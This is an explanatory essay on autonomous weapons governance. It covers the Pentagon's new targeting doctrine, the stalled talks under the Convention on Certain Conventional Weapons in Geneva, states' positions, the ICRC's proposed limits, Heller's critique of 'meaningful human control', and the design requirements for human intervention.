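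The Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine, which tells staffs how to choose and approve targets. It approved the new version in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article by the software company SoftwareSeni. The article interprets the doctrine as moving people from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that AI starts, which probably goes too far. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the doctrine as stating that humans initiate actions under current rules. It describes AI-initiated action under human control only as a possible later step. Both accounts are second-hand and the doctrine is not public, so the safest reading is that the Pentagon has prepared for AI to start strikes but does not yet allow it.

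### Geneva, November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist.

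*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal was weakened overnight. At about two in the morning, the wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a "significant step forward". The experts may well produce a useful text, but any member can still prevent it from becoming binding.

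Governments disagree mainly about whether existing law is enough:

- **States seeking a treaty.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. They argue that governments did not write the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.
- **United States.** It prefers voluntary norms. It argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties.
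- **Russia.** It maintains that existing law already governs these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- **China.** In a 2022 working paper it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.
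- **Ukraine.** Its interests point both ways. Its own rules reportedly prohibit the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, but Russian jamming gives it a strong reason to want weapons that work without a link.

China's proposal would have little effect if a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. For example, nobody could stop the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but there is no sign that it learned anything in flight, so it may lack one of the five features.

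Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in the 1990s. Such a treaty would bind only the states that join, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Five European countries near Russia decided in 2025 to leave it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage manufacturers and set a standard, but it would probably have the least effect on the armies that use these weapons most.

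### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately understand and predict. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful, but they could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also restrict how long, how widely and how often they attack, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

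A Phalanx gun at sea would probably pass, but the ten drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar would not, because they targeted people and had no link to an operator.

Critics of this proposal can argue that the alternative may be worse. Suppose enemy soldiers hold an isolated trench and jamming stops every piloted drone. An army forbidden to send an autonomous drone might shell the trench for an hour instead, which could kill more people, including any civilians nearby. Neither a shell nor the drone would recognise a soldier trying to surrender. This is a good argument against an absolute ban on targeting people, but a much weaker one against the limits on time and place, because it depends on the trench being isolated. It also assumes that the drone would replace the shells, when an army might well use both.

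### Heller's case against the ideal soldier

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, disputes the idea behind many of these proposals that human decision-making protects people in war. He argues that bias, fear, anger and exhaustion distort soldiers' decisions, and that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. He also argues that the decision to kill is made by the people who determine what a machine will target, while the machine only carries out targeting rules. He would therefore replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which people establish beforehand that a weapon can comply with the law.

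The accidents support part of Heller's argument. The crews of the Vincennes, the Patriot battery and the Gettysburg all formally had control, and all fired at the wrong aircraft. But Heller's claim that machines will do better is a forecast, and certification depends on tests that researchers are still developing. His account of who decides also fits older weapons better than newer ones. Engineers wrote the criteria that made Patriot classify a Tornado as a missile, and investigators could find and criticise those criteria. When software learns from examples what a military truck looks like, nobody has written the rule it applies, and its developers may not know what the rule is until the software fails.

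Heller considers the objection about accountability overstated as well. Critics worry that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime for a soldier, nobody will be guilty. A conviction usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the programmer, the tester and the commander may each have acted reasonably. Heller replies that a soldier's honest mistake is usually not a crime either. The investigators of the Vincennes accident opposed even disciplinary action.

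This answers the criminal-law objection fairly well, but accountability includes more than criminal trials. The Navy could relieve the Gettysburg's captain because he had made an identifiable decision with information that investigators could reconstruct. With an autonomous weapon, several people share the decision over months or years, and a drone without a communications link may leave no record. A commander is also responsible for subordinates' crimes that he or she should have prevented, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so that rule does not fit autonomous weapons well. Records of target selection, like those in the Senate draft, would not make anyone guilty, but they would help in both kinds of case, because investigators may be unable to determine guilt without them.

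The objection to autonomous weapons that Heller takes most seriously is that they may make wars easier to start. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers, and perhaps fewer foreign civilians, faces less opposition to using force. Gallego makes a similar point. Heller answers that most modern weapons have had this effect, which is true but does not make the effect less harmful.

### What designers have to build

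Testing has to cover a weapon's ability to recognise reasons not to attack as well as its ability to find targets. A drone that recognises 99% of tanks may still be unlawful to use where it cannot detect the civilians beside them. The requirement to retest after changes could also be expensive. If each new version had to pass 3,000 trials, as in the earlier calculation, a company that retrains its recognition software every two weeks would need about 78,000 trials a year. Most would have to be simulations, which may leave out new enemy tactics. It would be cheaper to retrain less often, or to separate the software that recognises targets from fixed limits that engineers need to test only once.

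Limits on time and area can partly replace a person's ability to call off an attack. In the earlier example of an empty field, someone wandered in about once every five hours. If a commander accepts at most a 2% chance that anyone enters during the search, a drone that cannot detect people may search for only about six minutes (−300 × ln 0.98). If a person can check its camera every few minutes and stop it, the search can safely last longer.

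Current law has no general rule on when a person must be able to intervene. But the duty to cancel an unlawful attack suggests that a person needs this ability when the attack's lawfulness depends on facts that may change before impact, and a person could detect the change but the machine could not. An attack on a truck in a town usually meets these conditions, while shooting down a missile headed for a warship seldom does. When the conditions are met, the designer should provide a communications link that survives jamming or make the weapon abandon the attack if the link fails.

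The Senate draft would go further by requiring a means of intervention or termination in every weapon it covers. How much this would change depends on whether a timer that ends the attack counts as a means of termination. If it does, an army could still send a drone with a strict time limit into an area with jamming. If only a person's command counts, the rule would exclude many of the drones that armies most want for areas where jamming cuts the link to the operator.
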